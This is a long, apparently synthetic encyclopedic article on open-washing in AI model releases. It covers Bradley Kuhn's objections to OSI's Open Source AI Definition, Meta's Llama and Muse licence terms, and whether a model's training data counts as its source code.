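# Bradley Kuhn on "open" AI model releases, open weights and open-washing

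## Open source, open weights and Meta's Llama licence from 2023

In software licensing, "open source" describes programs whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on, under a licence that sets no limits on who uses the program or for what. Since 2023 some AI companies, most prominently Meta, have applied the term to language models that they offer for download under their own licence terms. They usually publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which determine how it responds to an input, but not the training data. Bradley M. Kuhn, a long-standing advocate of free software, is among the critics who deny that such releases give users the freedoms the term implies.

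Kuhn is policy fellow at Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC), a US charity that supports free and open source software projects and enforces some of their licences. He dates his work in the movement to 1992 in *Bradley Kuhn*, his candidate profile for a board election. From 2001 to 2005 he was executive director of the Free Software Foundation (FSF), which publishes the GNU General Public License (GPL), and he led its enforcement of that licence. The GPL is the main example of copyleft, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on the same freedoms. Kuhn also invented the Affero GPL, which extends this requirement to programs that people use over a network without receiving a copy. He was SFC's main volunteer from 2006, became its first employee in 2011, and works there on GPL enforcement and licensing policy.

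### Software freedom and the Open Source Definition

Software freedom is the users' freedom to run, study, change and share a program. The FSF counts four freedoms, starting from zero, and freedom 0 is the freedom to run the program for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a US non-profit that approves licences, uses the ten criteria of the Open Source Definition (OSD). Points 5 and 6 matter most for AI models. Under point 5, a licence "must not discriminate against any person or group of persons." Under point 6, it must not restrict anyone from using the program "in a specific field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research. Neither point has an exception for very large companies or for uses that most people would think harmful.

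Both traditions also require source code. Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into the machine code that a computer runs. Someone who has only the machine code can run and copy it, but studying it is slow and changing it is nearly impossible. The FSF therefore says that studying and changing a program requires access to its source, and point 2 of the OSD requires source in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. The GPL's term, Corresponding Source, is broader, covering everything needed to build, install, run and modify the program. Software freedom therefore requires both the source and a licence that permits the intended use.

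### What an AI release contains

No single part of a language model serves as its source code. A release can contain up to six things, each of which lets a user do something different.

| Part | What it is | What a user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers the model learned in training | Run the model, and alter it by training it further |
| Inference code | The program that loads the weights and computes outputs | Run the model on one's own machine and see how it computes an answer |
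| Training code | The programs that prepared the data and trained the model | Study the method and repeat it on other data |
| Training data | The text, images and other material the model learned from | Inspect what went in; with the training code and enough computing power, rebuild the model with changes |
| Documentation | Model cards, test results, descriptions of the data | Learn the model's intended uses and known faults |
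| Licence | The legal terms for the other parts | Know which of the above is lawful |

Gabriel Toscano, a public-policy student at Duke University, defined three terms in a talk that appears in the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025*. Open access means only that the model is publicly available. Open weights means that people can get the trained parameters. Open source requires both, plus code, data and a licence that guarantees the four freedoms. His definition of open source is stricter about data than OSI's own Open Source AI Definition of October 2024. Developers use the terms less carefully. Toscano collected records of about 20,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and nearly 60 per cent of those labelled "open" had no licence. Under ordinary copyright law, users of those models cannot be sure whether they may do anything with the files.

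Critics call it open-washing when a company describes a product as open although its terms or missing parts deny users the freedoms the word implies. The term covers two complaints, and a company can fix one without fixing the other. The first is that the licence excludes certain people or forbids certain uses. The second is that the company has withheld parts that outsiders need to study or rebuild the model. No licence can fix the second problem, because permission to modify training code is useless to someone who does not have the code.

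Llama, Meta's family of language models, has been criticised both for its licence and for what its releases leave out. *Case-in-Point*, a post on OSI's forum, lists what Meta would have to do before Llama could count as open source AI. Meta would have to change the licence and supply the training code, the code that prepared the data, the addresses of all the public data, the provenance of data that others could obtain, and a detailed account of the private data. Meta has said little about the private data. *Llama 4*, an entry in the OSAI Index, which examines model releases piece by piece, gives Meta's description of the training data as a "mix of publicly available" and other material. In October 2024, whether weights without the data can give software freedom at all became a separate dispute. The complaint about the licence is older and easier to settle, because anyone can read the licence.

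### The terms of the Llama licence

Meta restricted the first Llama, released in February 2023, to research, according to SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide*. Llama 2 followed in July 2023 with permission for most commercial use, and Meta called it open source. Section 1(a) of the later Llama 4 agreement, which a commenter quoted on the Open Source Initiative's forum, grants a broad licence to use, copy, distribute and modify the materials worldwide without royalties, but the conditions attached to it are the problem.

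The best-known restriction is about size. Under section 2 of the Llama 2 licence, which Meta publishes with the weights, a company has no rights if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the model's release, unless Meta grants them "in its sole discretion". For Llama 2, that month was June 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Critics have sometimes overstated the reach of this clause. Vaughan-Nichols (2023), in *Meta can call Llama 2 open source as much as it likes*, quoted Stefano Maffulli, then OSI's executive director, who took it to cover a start-up that "grows as big" as Amazon or Google. As worded, the test applies only once, on release day, so a firm that passed 700 million users in 2024 would keep its rights to Llama 2. It would face the test again with each new version, since Meta's *LLAMA 3.1 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*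 repeats the clause with a new date. Few companies exceed the limit, but point 5 of the OSD forbids discrimination against any group, however small or rich.

Llama 2's licence also barred users from using Llama or its output to improve any other large language model, except Llama 2 itself and models derived from it. A university could not train its own small model on Llama's answers. OSI's 2023 objection does not cite this ban, but the ban fits point 6 of the OSD well, since building a rival model is a field of endeavour like any other. Meta dropped the ban in the Llama 3.1 agreement. Under the Llama 3.2 licence on Meta's site, anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to train or improve a model, and then distributes that model, must still begin its name with "Llama". Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* keeps this rule. This is a real loosening, and neither point 5 nor point 6 covers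 a branding duty. The rule is still odd, because point 4 of the OSD lets a licence require a modified version to carry a different name from the original, so that users can tell them apart, while Meta requires the Llama name even for a model that contains none of its weights and was only trained on Llama's output.

The plainest conflict with point 6 is that every version since Llama 2 requires users to follow an acceptable-use policy, which lists forbidden purposes. The licence refers to a web page for the list instead of including it, and Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 directs readers to that page for the "most recent copy". Toscano made a related complaint that the linked policies for DeepSeek's and Grok's models can change over time, which makes it hard for users to track what they have agreed to.

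The remaining condition is geographical. In the acceptable-use policy for Llama 4, Meta withholds the basic grant of rights for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. People who only use a product containing such a model are exempt. Under Meta's guidance, someone who lives in the EU and works for a company based elsewhere may use the multimodal models for that job, but not for their own purposes. A licence that treats people differently based on where they live fails point 5. The clause does not cover text-only models, so Toscano's description of it as a ban on use within the EU is too broad. The exclusion also predates Llama 4. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, which is about Llama 3.x, the Open Source Initiative objects that Meta excluded people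 in the EU without explanation.

### Who objected, and on what grounds

OSI and Karen Sandler, SFC's executive director, made the public case against the licence, not Kuhn. His only known direct comment on Llama is a brief remark about Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the lack of a trademark on "open source". The analysis of the Llama terms should therefore not be attributed to him, even where he would probably agree with it.

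Within days of Llama 2's release, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, which argues that the licence's limit on commercial use and its acceptable-use policy conflict with points 5 and 6 of the Open Source Definition. OSI reasoned that open source lets people decide how and where to use a technology "without the need to engage with another party", which users cannot do if they must ask Meta first, even if Meta agrees. It also argued that nobody can know in advance where a technology will prove useful. The Linux kernel, for example, ended up in medical devices and rockets. Meta's policy prohibited uses involving controlled substances and critical infrastructure, areas where a language model might do a great deal of good. OSI objected even to the requirement that users obey the law, because laws differ between countries and some are unjust.

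OSI objected to Meta calling Llama open source while restricting it for competitive reasons. It did not dispute that Meta could impose such restrictions.

Sandler reached the same verdict from the text, telling Vaughan-Nichols that the limit on the number of users "makes it non-free and not open source" and that the licence had some trappings of an open source licence but the opposite result. She also argued that the policy's prohibitions are so broad that much would depend on who applied them, a point OSI had not stressed: a mass email might count as spam, and a critical article as defamation. These vague prohibitions may matter more to users than the 700-million clause, which affects almost nobody, because they could apply to anyone. She had also seen no public drafting or comment process, which she considered necessary for any serious attempt to introduce a new licence.

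### Meta's case for the label

Meta's representatives mostly pointed to the benefits of release. Zuckerberg argued in July 2023 that open source drives innovation because many more developers can build with the technology. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told the BBC that open source would make Llama 2 "safer and better", because outsiders would find its faults, and would take such systems out of the "clammy hands" of the big technology companies. LWN's *Zuckerberg*, an item on a Linux news site, quotes a July 2024 essay in which Zuckerberg added that open source would keep power over AI from being concentrated in a few companies. In December 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Llama did not meet OSI's definition and that a Meta vice president, Manohar Paluri, thought it "ridiculous" to imagine AI enclosed behind a paid interface.

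Some of Clegg's claims are sound. Far more people could run, test and adapt Llama 2 than a model kept on its maker's servers. Amanda Brock, head of the industry body OpenUK, acknowledged that OSI had not approved the licence but still welcomed a "significant release of Open Technology". Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Hugging Face, took a similar view in Fortune's 2023 report, calling Llama 2 not fully open source but far more open than what came before. Even if all of Clegg's claims are true, they do not show that the licence is open source, because they are about the effects of wide access and the OSD is about who has permission to do what.

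Meta could have made a better argument, that the OSD is a standard for software and weights may not be software in the relevant sense. OSI partly conceded this in 2023 when it wrote "even assuming the term can be validly applied" to a language model. If the OSD does not cover weights, Meta did not violate it by restricting them. But the Llama licence also covered Meta's code, to which the OSD does apply. Calling weights "open source" also relies on a reputation that programs earned under rules against excluding people and purposes. It is hard to see why those two rules in particular, out of the OSD's ten, should not apply to weights.

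### Meta's models of 2026

Meta has since replaced Llama with a family of models called Muse, which it offers on three different sets of terms. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's most capable models on 12 October 2026. Meta offers these through an online interface and has not made their weights public. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, speaking for Meta, gave security and performance as the reasons it generally does not open source its most advanced technology.

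Three days later Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta accurately calls the model "open-weight" and places it under a custom Muse Model License with "limited commercial terms". Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, found in that licence nearly every restriction he had criticised in earlier ones. Products must display the words "Built with Muse". Companies that deploy the model and take in more than $20 million a month across their whole business need a separate agreement with Meta. The licence again includes an acceptable-use policy, and its terms extend to the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether anyone can safely train another model on them. It does permit internal research and applications. As with Llama, the commercial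 limit fails point 5 of the OSD and the use policy fails point 6. The new limit affects far more companies, because $240 million a year is the revenue of a mid-sized company, while only giants reached Llama's threshold of 700 million users. Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant breaches. He may be right, but those users would depend on Meta's forbearance, which is the dependence OSI complained of in 2023.

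The label now also has some legal value, because the EU's AI Act exempts truly open-source models from certain documentation duties if they pose no systemic risk. Kitson presents Muse Spark Open as taking advantage of this exemption, but the release's revenue limit and list of forbidden uses make its claim look weak.

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a smaller model of 30 billion parameters, in August 2026. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) lists its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that OSI approves and that has no user threshold, use policy or excluded territory. The developer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the change in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, calling the new licence "clean" and the old Llama licences "janky". Zuckerberg published a long essay alongside the model, and Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, reported that he warned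 against leaving advanced AI in the control of a few companies or governments. In *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*, The Nightly counted at least 16 uses of the phrase "open source" in the essay. The phrase is fair for Glimmer's licence, but as The Nightly also noted, users can download and alter the model without getting everything that went into it, and Apache 2.0 gives them no way to demand the rest.

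## October 2024: whether weights without training data give software freedom

SFC and OSI both wanted people to be able to run, study, change and share AI systems, but in October 2024 they disagreed about whether this requires a model's training data as well as its weights. SFC described an ideal system on 25 October, OSI released its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) on 28 October, and Kuhn published his objection to the OSAID on 31 October.

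### SFC's ideal

Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) convened a committee in 2022 to consider how copyleft applied to tools like Copilot, the code-writing assistant that Microsoft's GitHub had announced. According to *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024), the committee's focus changed as models multiplied and it saw that the public could not reproduce any of them. It limited itself to programming assistants and decided to describe the best one it could imagine. It deliberately avoided setting a minimum standard, because companies would then hope to present whatever they already sold as "FOSS enough", where FOSS means free and open source software.

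The statement has three clauses. Under clause 1, developers would build the system using only FOSS, and people would use it only to create FOSS, "never for proprietary software". As a licence term, the restriction on use would violate freedom 0 and point 6 of the OSD, since writing proprietary software is a field of endeavour. The committee did not contradict itself, because it was describing an ideal and not drafting a licence, but its ideal differs from software freedom. A system could give its users all four freedoms and still miss the ideal because a user wrote a proprietary program with it.

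Clause 2, headed "FOSS in, FOSS out, and FOSS throughout", calls for a FOSS licence on all the software and "generally useful technical information" that went into the system. This includes the data-cleaning code, the model's architecture, the weights, and the hyperparameters, which are settings that developers choose before training, such as how fast the model learns. Developers would also have to identify all the training data, make it freely available on the internet, and ensure it is under a FOSS licence. These requirements are separate, since a list of web addresses identifies data without licensing it, and anyone can read a newspaper's website without having permission to republish the articles.

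Clause 3 is about output. Models sometimes repeat passages of their training data word for word, which the committee calls recitation. If an assistant recites part of a GPL program, a programmer who pastes the result into another program may take on the GPL's obligations without knowing it. The ideal system would warn the programmer and help them add the right licence notices.

The committee wrote that the statement was "not intended to be prescriptive nor definitional", so it is not SFC's test of which models are free.

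### What the OSAID requires

Under the OSAID, developers must supply the model's parameters (chiefly the weights), the complete source code for training and running it, and what the Open Source Initiative calls "data information". This information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". Developers must describe all the training data, including any they cannot share, and say where it came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it. They must also list the training data that is publicly available or available from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to get it.

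OSI applies the same rule to weights on their own. "Open Source weights" must come with the data information and code used to produce them, so most of what the industry calls open weights would not qualify.

In Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, OSI sorts training data into four classes:

- Open data, which anyone may copy and reshare. Developers must share it.
- Public data, which others can inspect for as long as it stays online. Developers must say where it is.
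- Obtainable data, which others can get, sometimes by paying. Developers must say where to get it.
- Unshareable data, such as personal medical records. Developers must describe it closely enough that a hospital could assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

These explanations are stricter than the definition. The Open Source Initiative's *Clarifying Misunderstandings About the Open Source AI Definition* likewise includes "all legally shareable data" in what people need to modify a system. The OSAID's text requires developers only to list the public data and say where to find it, not to provide a copy. The difference matters because web pages disappear, as OSI acknowledges in its answers. Anyone applying the definition strictly would have to follow its text, not these explanations.

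### Kuhn's argument and his doubt

Kuhn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, objects that the OSAID does not require "reproducibility by the public of the scientific process of building these systems". He attributes this to the OSAID's weak requirements for the licensing and disclosure of training sets. (SFC's site now spells his name Kühn.)

A user who has the Corresponding Source of an ordinary program can build it, check that the result matches what the vendor shipped, and build a changed version. The equivalent of building a language model is training it, which requires the data. Suppose a developer trained a model partly on ten million private documents. An outsider could learn from the data information what kind of documents they were and how the developer filtered them. The outsider could then train a similar model on other documents, as OSI intends,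 but could not check whether a fault in the original model came from the private documents.

The usual reply is that data is separate from the program, so it can stay proprietary while the program remains open source. For example, a free word processor does not become proprietary when someone writes a secret letter in it. Kuhn thinks this reasoning fails for language models because "the line between data and code is so easily crossed". He does not explain further, but the reason is probably that the letter doesn't change how the word processor behaves, while a model's behaviour comes largely from its training data.

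He then says that publicly available training sets under free licences are "the ideal and preferred form for modification" of these systems. This wording is close to the GPL's legal definition of source code as the preferred form of a work for making modifications to it. If Kuhn is right, publishing weights without training data is like shipping a program without its source code.

But Kuhn writes that he does not know "for sure (yet)" whether using only such training sets is the one way to respect users' rights. He hesitates because training collapses the data, "in essence, via highly lossy compression", into a table of numbers, and he finds the result "philosophically much more complicated" than a compiled program and its Corresponding Source. Lossy compression makes a file smaller by discarding detail, as JPEG does with photographs, so nobody can recover the original in full.

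Kuhn gives the comparison as a reason for doubt, not as an argument that weights are useless without the data. It can support either side. If weights are compressed data, some of the data survives in them, and the licences on that data may matter to everyone who copies the weights. SFC worries about recitation for the same reason. On the other hand, the GPL's idea of *corresponding* source fits weights badly. Training discards so much that no particular number in the weights corresponds to a particular document, whereas a programmer can usually trace a stretch of machine code back to the lines that produced it.

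Kuhn allows that there may be "an acceptable spot for compromise" on the licensing and availability of training sets and on reproducibility, but he expects even the best thinkers to need ten years or more to find it. This uncertainty is the basis for his complaint that OSI acted too soon. He also thinks software activists should not decide alone, since novelists, painters and musicians made much of the training material. He firmly asserts that the OSAID does not secure public reproducibility and that nobody has shown that users can do without it, but he does not claim to have proved that every free model needs freely licensed data.

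### Whether training data is source code

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2024) was much less hesitant. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, he wrote that for a neural network "the training data is the source code", because "it's how the model gets programmed", and concluded that OSI's definition "makes no sense". One of his readers extended the analogy by calling the weights machine code.

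Training data is like source code in that it shapes what the finished product does. But nobody can read trillions of words of text, edit them and predict the effect, as a programmer can with a function. Data also determines less of the result than source code does, because developers who choose different architectures or hyperparameters will get different models from the same data. Kuhn's point about reproducibility depends only on the weaker claim that nobody can rebuild a model without its data.

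OSI replied that AI systems "are not programmed in the conventional sense". They acquire their abilities during training, they often behave in ways nobody can predict or explain, and even their creators struggle to replicate a training run. This is true and a fair answer to Schneier's wording, but it is a poor answer to Kuhn, because users may need the data whether or not it counts as source code. The difficulty of exact replication doesn't matter here, since OSI itself asks only that a skilled person be able to build a "substantially equivalent" system, and having the data would make that far easier. OSI is also inconsistent. It says that training data is not what practitioners "necessarily use" as part of the preferred form for modifying a model, and later that all four classes of data can be part of that form.

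A better test appears in the same answers, where OSI says the point of requiring source is to give everyone "the same rights and ability to fork as the original developers". Forking a project means copying it and developing the copy independently. This test does not depend on an analogy between data and code. A company that keeps its training data private can remove a bad source and retrain the model, but outsiders cannot. Weights-only releases therefore fail the test, as does a model that meets the OSAID but relied heavily on private data. The second failure is Kuhn's objection, expressed in OSI's terms.

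### Data that developers may not republish

OSI's legal argument is stronger. Privacy rules protect medical records, and much Indigenous knowledge has its own protections that do not allow open sharing. Copyright law often lets a developer train on a work but not redistribute it. All Things Open, the site of an open source conference, gives the example of the EU's exceptions for text and data mining. The public domain also differs between countries, so a developer who may lawfully use a text cannot always promise that others may. OSI warns that requiring all data to be open would shrink open source AI to a "tiny" niche.

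Schneier accepted that OSI "has a point here" and suggested calling such models "open weights". The FSF took a similar position, which Maffulli (2025), then OSI's executive director, quoted in the slide deck *What is Open Source AI*. The FSF said a developer might have valid moral reasons to withhold personal medical data. It would still call the whole application nonfree, though using it "could be ethically excusable".

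This seems the right way to handle the hard cases. A hospital that protects its patients' records does nothing wrong, but outsiders still cannot retrain its model. OSI's legal argument shows why the data is missing and why a strict rule would have drawbacks, but not that users are free to rebuild something when they lack a necessary part.

The exception also covers much more than hospital data. In the *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a centre that studies large models, Meta says its training data includes public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's conversations with Meta AI. Meta has good privacy reasons not to publish those conversations. Under the OSAID, it could withhold them and still call a model open source if it described them fully and met the other requirements. A company might even make data unshareable by signing a contract that forbids sharing it.

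### Fine-tuning without the data

People constantly modify published models without seeing the training data. They do this by fine-tuning, which means briefly continuing the training on a small set of new examples to adjust the existing weights. On this basis, SLi (2023) argued in *DeVault*, a reader's comment on the news site LWN, that weights are "a more practical 'source'" for most users. Few people could afford to retrain a large model even if they had everything else they needed. SLi added that data and code without weights would not be open enough to count as open source, which seems right because most users could do little with data and code alone.

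Members of OSI's board made a similar case the day after the OSAID's release. The vice chair, Thierry Carrez, said that rebuilding models was not a practical goal if "only a handful of companies and a handful of governments" had the resources (Brockmeier, 2024, *OSI board AMA at All Things Open*). Some critics go further and consider the OSAID too strict. According to Maffulli, they argue that the thousands of models derived from Llama show that people can fork a model without even the training code.

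Those derivatives are good evidence that weights alone give people real power to change a model. The argument from cost is weaker. Readers of Brockmeier's article pointed out that people can already rebuild small models on ordinary hardware, and that in the early days of open source few people had computers or compilers either. People can also benefit from a freedom they never use. Most users of Linux have never compiled it, but they benefit because others can compile it.

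Fine-tuning also does little for the freedom to study. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US non-profit, publishes its Olmo language models together with their training data. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes research that relied on this data. Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's data, and copies of the model saved during training, to show that paraphrased benchmark questions in the training data can make a model's progress look greater than it is. Someone with only the final weights would see a high score but could not search the data for the questions. Another group searched the data to investigate how models reason about drug names. Ai2 has an interest in promoting its own approach, but researchers probably could not have done the benchmark study properly without the data.

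Which form people prefer therefore depends on what they want to change. Someone who wants a model to answer more politely will want the weights, but someone who wants a model that never learned from pirated books will want the data and the training code, because fine-tuning can discourage a model from quoting a book but can't undo what it learned from it. The GPL is written as if a work has one preferred form for modification, and a language model seems to have at least two. This supports Kuhn's doubt more than his stated preference for data.

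### Three releases compared

Three published models show how much the choice of test matters. Llama 4 is the newest Llama model that Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* lists beside the Muse models. Muse Glimmer is an example of a weights-only release under a standard software licence, and Olmo 3.1 is an example of a model released with its training data.

| | Llama 4 | Muse Glimmer 30B | Olmo 3.1 32B Think |
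|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Meta | Meta | Ai2 |
| Licence for the weights | Llama 4 Community License | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| Training code | Not published | Not published | Published |
| Training data | General description only | Not published | Published, under an open data licence |
| OSD licence test | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| OSAID | Fails | Fails | Probably passes |
| SFC's ideal | Falls far short | Falls far short | Comes closest, but most of the data is not under a FOSS licence |

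Llama 4 fails the OSD because of its user limit, its use policy and its EU exclusion. Pamela Chestek of OSI's board said of systems with commercial limits that "we don't even need to get into the weeds" about data. Even under a licence without those restrictions, Llama 4 would fail the OSAID because code and data information are missing. The European Open Source AI Index found no datasheet (a document describing the training data) for it.

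Of the three, Glimmer most clearly separates the licence from the missing parts. Amanda Brock of OpenUK said that it has a "true open source licence" but is not fully open source, because Meta released only the weights (Saini, 2026, *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*). Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) calls it "open source" in its title. The post says that Meta distilled Glimmer from Muse, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. To rebuild Glimmer, an outsider would therefore need the larger model or its outputs, as well as any other training data. Meta also says little about the data behind its larger models. Its public summary for Muse Spark (Meta, 2026) describes the public datasets it does not name only as "a range", whereas the OSAID would require a complete list.

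In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger and colleagues (2025) report releasing "every stage, checkpoint, data point, and dependency" that went into the model. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* links to the weights, datasets and training code for version 3.1, released in December 2025. In 2024, volunteers testing the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) passed an earlier OLMo and failed Llama 2, although the Open Source Initiative says these results are not certifications. Olmo 3.1 appears to meet all of the definition's requirements.

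It is harder to say whether Olmo's data is free. In *Making a switch* (2024), Ai2 announced that it would move Dolma, the collection used to train the first OLMo, to the ODC-By licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the data with attribution. *Dolma 3 Pool*, the collection from which Ai2 drew data for Olmo 3, has the same licence. Ai2 adds that the pool is "intended for research and educational use", which doesn't ban other uses but fits awkwardly with the freedom to use it for any purpose.

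The larger difficulty is the material inside the collection. About 87 per cent of it, or 8.14 trillion of 9.31 trillion tokens (fragments of words), comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ai2 can license its own work in assembling the collection, but it cannot give away the rights of the people who wrote the pages. Ai2's *Dolma*, the description of the original collection, warns users that the licences and terms of the original sources also bind them. The University of Washington's *olmo-mix-1124 Dataset* adds that Common Crawl's terms apply to the data for OLMo 2. Ai2 has identified and published its data, as SFC's ideal requires, but most of it is not under a FOSS licence. Olmo also fails clause 1 of the ideal, because Apache 2.0 lets people use the model to write proprietary software.

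If freely licensed data were necessary for software freedom, Olmo and Llama would both be nonfree, even though outsiders with enough computing power can rebuild Olmo but not Llama. That is a good reason not to make SFC's ideal a minimum requirement, and neither SFC nor Kuhn proposed doing so. One possible compromise would require developers to publish all the training data without requiring a free licence on every document. Olmo would meet this requirement, unlike Glimmer. However, anyone who copied the data to retrain the model would bear the copyright risk, and no developer could use medical records.

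Another approach is to grade releases. Brockmeier (2026), in *MOT*, describes the Model Openness Framework, which a Linux Foundation working group introduced in April 2024. Its lowest class covers models that people may use and fine-tune without restriction. The middle class adds the code for training and evaluation, and only the top class requires the training data. Models with overly restrictive terms receive no class, so Llama 4 would probably not qualify. Users can see from a model's class what they will receive, but the framework does not specify how high a model must rank for its users to have software freedom.

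## 2024 to 2025: the dispute over the label "open source AI"

Besides objecting to the OSAID's rule on training data, Kuhn argued that OSI had defined "open source AI" so early that it weakened the term it was supposed to protect.

### Dilution by the term's guardian

Users can rely on a label like "open source" instead of reading licences if they trust whoever decides what qualifies. For software, OSI made that decision. Kuhn had spent months of work over 30 years keeping activists like himself in public agreement with OSI, whose approach is friendlier to business. He could always tell people that anything OSI called open source gave them all the rights they deserved. On 31 October 2024, he wrote that he could not say so again unless OSI revoked the OSAID.

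He traced the problem to OSI's decision, during drafting, that a definition no existing system could meet would be pointless. There were few language models to examine in 2024, and a committee looking for a rule that those few could satisfy will tend to accept whatever their makers chose to publish. Kuhn called this an automatic bias towards "first movers", and thought it gave extra weight to companies that would profit if OSI declared their existing systems open source. OSI had also come to AI late, through a project with Microsoft's GitHub as its "Thought Leader". In his view, OSI's haste made it an easy target for regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the body that sets its rules.

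OSI could have required public training data and still had models to approve, so its worry about an empty category was exaggerated. *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (Cassel, 2024) pointed out that Ai2 was already releasing models with their training data. Within three weeks of the OSAID's release, the chipmaker AMD had announced models with all their training details, and the French company Pleias had published two trillion tokens of permissively licensed text.

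But Kuhn's claim that OSI had endorsed "demonstrably bad" systems also lacks support, since he named none. Llama, the most prominent first mover, does not meet the OSAID, and the OLMo model that passed the volunteers' test was released with its data.

Kuhn contrasted the OSAID with the Open Source Definition, which he dates to February 1999. By then industry had been using free programs such as the GNU C Compiler for at least twelve years. OSI also took much of the definition's text from guidelines developed independently by Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of Linux, so OSI was not the only authority on what "open source" meant. Some Debian developers tried to act as a check on OSI again in 2024 by calling for a resolution that the OSAID did not comply with those guidelines.

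OSI's supporters rejected the charge of haste. McCoy Smith, a lawyer who ran for OSI's board in 2025, had watched its staff travel the world to collect comments on the draft. OSI counts more than 100 participants from 27 countries in its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025). That is a good answer to the objection that OSI consulted too few people, but Kuhn's complaint was mainly about timing, and none of the participants could have had a decade's experience with systems that were only a few years old.

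Kuhn also objected to whom OSI had consulted. Programmers could write the OSD because it dealt only with software, which they made themselves, but he asked where the artists and writers had been while OSI drafted the OSAID. He said he would not call anyone in OSI's leadership, or himself, a great thinker in art or writing.

Kuhn expected the damage to last because, once companies relied on version 1.0 to call their systems open source, OSI would find it nearly impossible to tell them that the same systems no longer qualified. He therefore expected only small revisions, and asked OSI to rename the document "current recommendations", which it could revise without taking a label away from anyone.

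Bruce Perens, who wrote the original OSD, told Cassel that the OSAID "dilutes the Open Source brand." He also said that, now that AI had its own definition, someone would soon write a "Commercial Open Source Definition" without the rights that companies find troublesome.

OSI said it had to move quickly to prevent companies from taking over the term. Kuhn replied that a definition would not stop them. Because OSI had failed to pursue a trademark on "open source" in its early days, he said, it could not prevent "Mark Zuckerberg and his cronies" from using the term for Facebook and Instagram, "let alone his new Llama product". The remark does not address Llama's licence.

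A definition can still have force without a trademark if lawmakers adopt it. Carlo Piana, an OSI director seeking re-election, relied on this in *A Vision for OSI's Future* (Piana 2025). He argued that the EU's AI Act made a clear definition necessary at once, and that "opportunistic players" would have diluted the term while OSI waited. Kuhn also feared that the term would be diluted, but he thought an early definition would cause this.

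### OSI's reply of February 2025

In February 2025 the Open Source Initiative answered its critics in a post about Llama 3. It complained that "a couple of individuals", whom it did not name, were mixing their criticisms of the OSAID with Meta's abuse of the term "open source", and accused them of supporting Meta's efforts and spreading fear and doubt. Meta's open-washing and OSI's protests against it both predated the OSAID.

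OSI was right about the dates, since it had first objected to Llama 2's label in July 2023. But the dates do not refute Kuhn, who had said only that OSI could not stop Meta, not that the OSAID was to blame for Meta's conduct. The accusation of helping Meta was also unfair to critics such as Richard Fontana, who condemned the Llama licence as firmly as OSI did.

OSI also wrote that there was "no need to bring up" the OSAID to judge Llama 3, because its licence already failed the OSD. That undercuts the idea that OSI needed a new definition to deal with Meta, and Fontana made the same point in arguing for repeal.

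### Fontana's case for repeal

Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat and a former OSI director, ran for the board in 2025 on a joint platform with Kuhn. Four of OSI's affiliated organisations nominated Kuhn for a seat that affiliates vote on, and Fontana ran for one that individual members vote on. Their first proposal was to repeal the OSAID. They also wanted OSI to create a process for reviewing licences it had already approved, to remove what they called a "code of silence" from the agreement that directors sign, and to welcome directors who insist on using FOSS for their OSI work.

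They described themselves as "not dogmatic" about repeal and would have accepted turning the OSAID into preliminary, non-binding recommendations. OSI would then study the question and consult the community, perhaps for 5 or 10 years, before adopting a formal definition.

Fontana defended the proposal on OSI's election forum, where pchestek's *What do you think of the Open Source AI Definition?* had asked all the candidates for their views. He separated two questions that the OSAID had combined. The first is whether a licence that discriminates between users or uses can be open source. Almost everyone in the movement says no, and Fontana thought that much of the open-washing in AI consisted of releasing models under such licences. The second is what should count as a model's source code, which he called the most difficult policy issue of the time. He thought OSI should have concentrated on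 the first question, where people agreed, instead of trying to settle the second with a compromise between "irreconcilable views" that pleased practically nobody.

Another participant asked Fontana how he would counter Meta's lobbying over the meaning of "open source" in the EU's AI Act. He said he would rely on the OSD and about 27 years of common understanding. By that standard, licences with restrictions like Llama's are not open source, and neither is anything released under them. He called the Meta problem "relatively simple" because regulators could reject Llama on that basis without deciding anything about training data.

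One critic of the OSAID's data rule saw a drawback to repealing the OSAID for demanding too little data: OSI could end up looking only at the licence and requiring no data at all. A company could then publish weights and the code to run them under an approved licence, withhold the data and the training code, and call the result open source, which the OSAID forbids.

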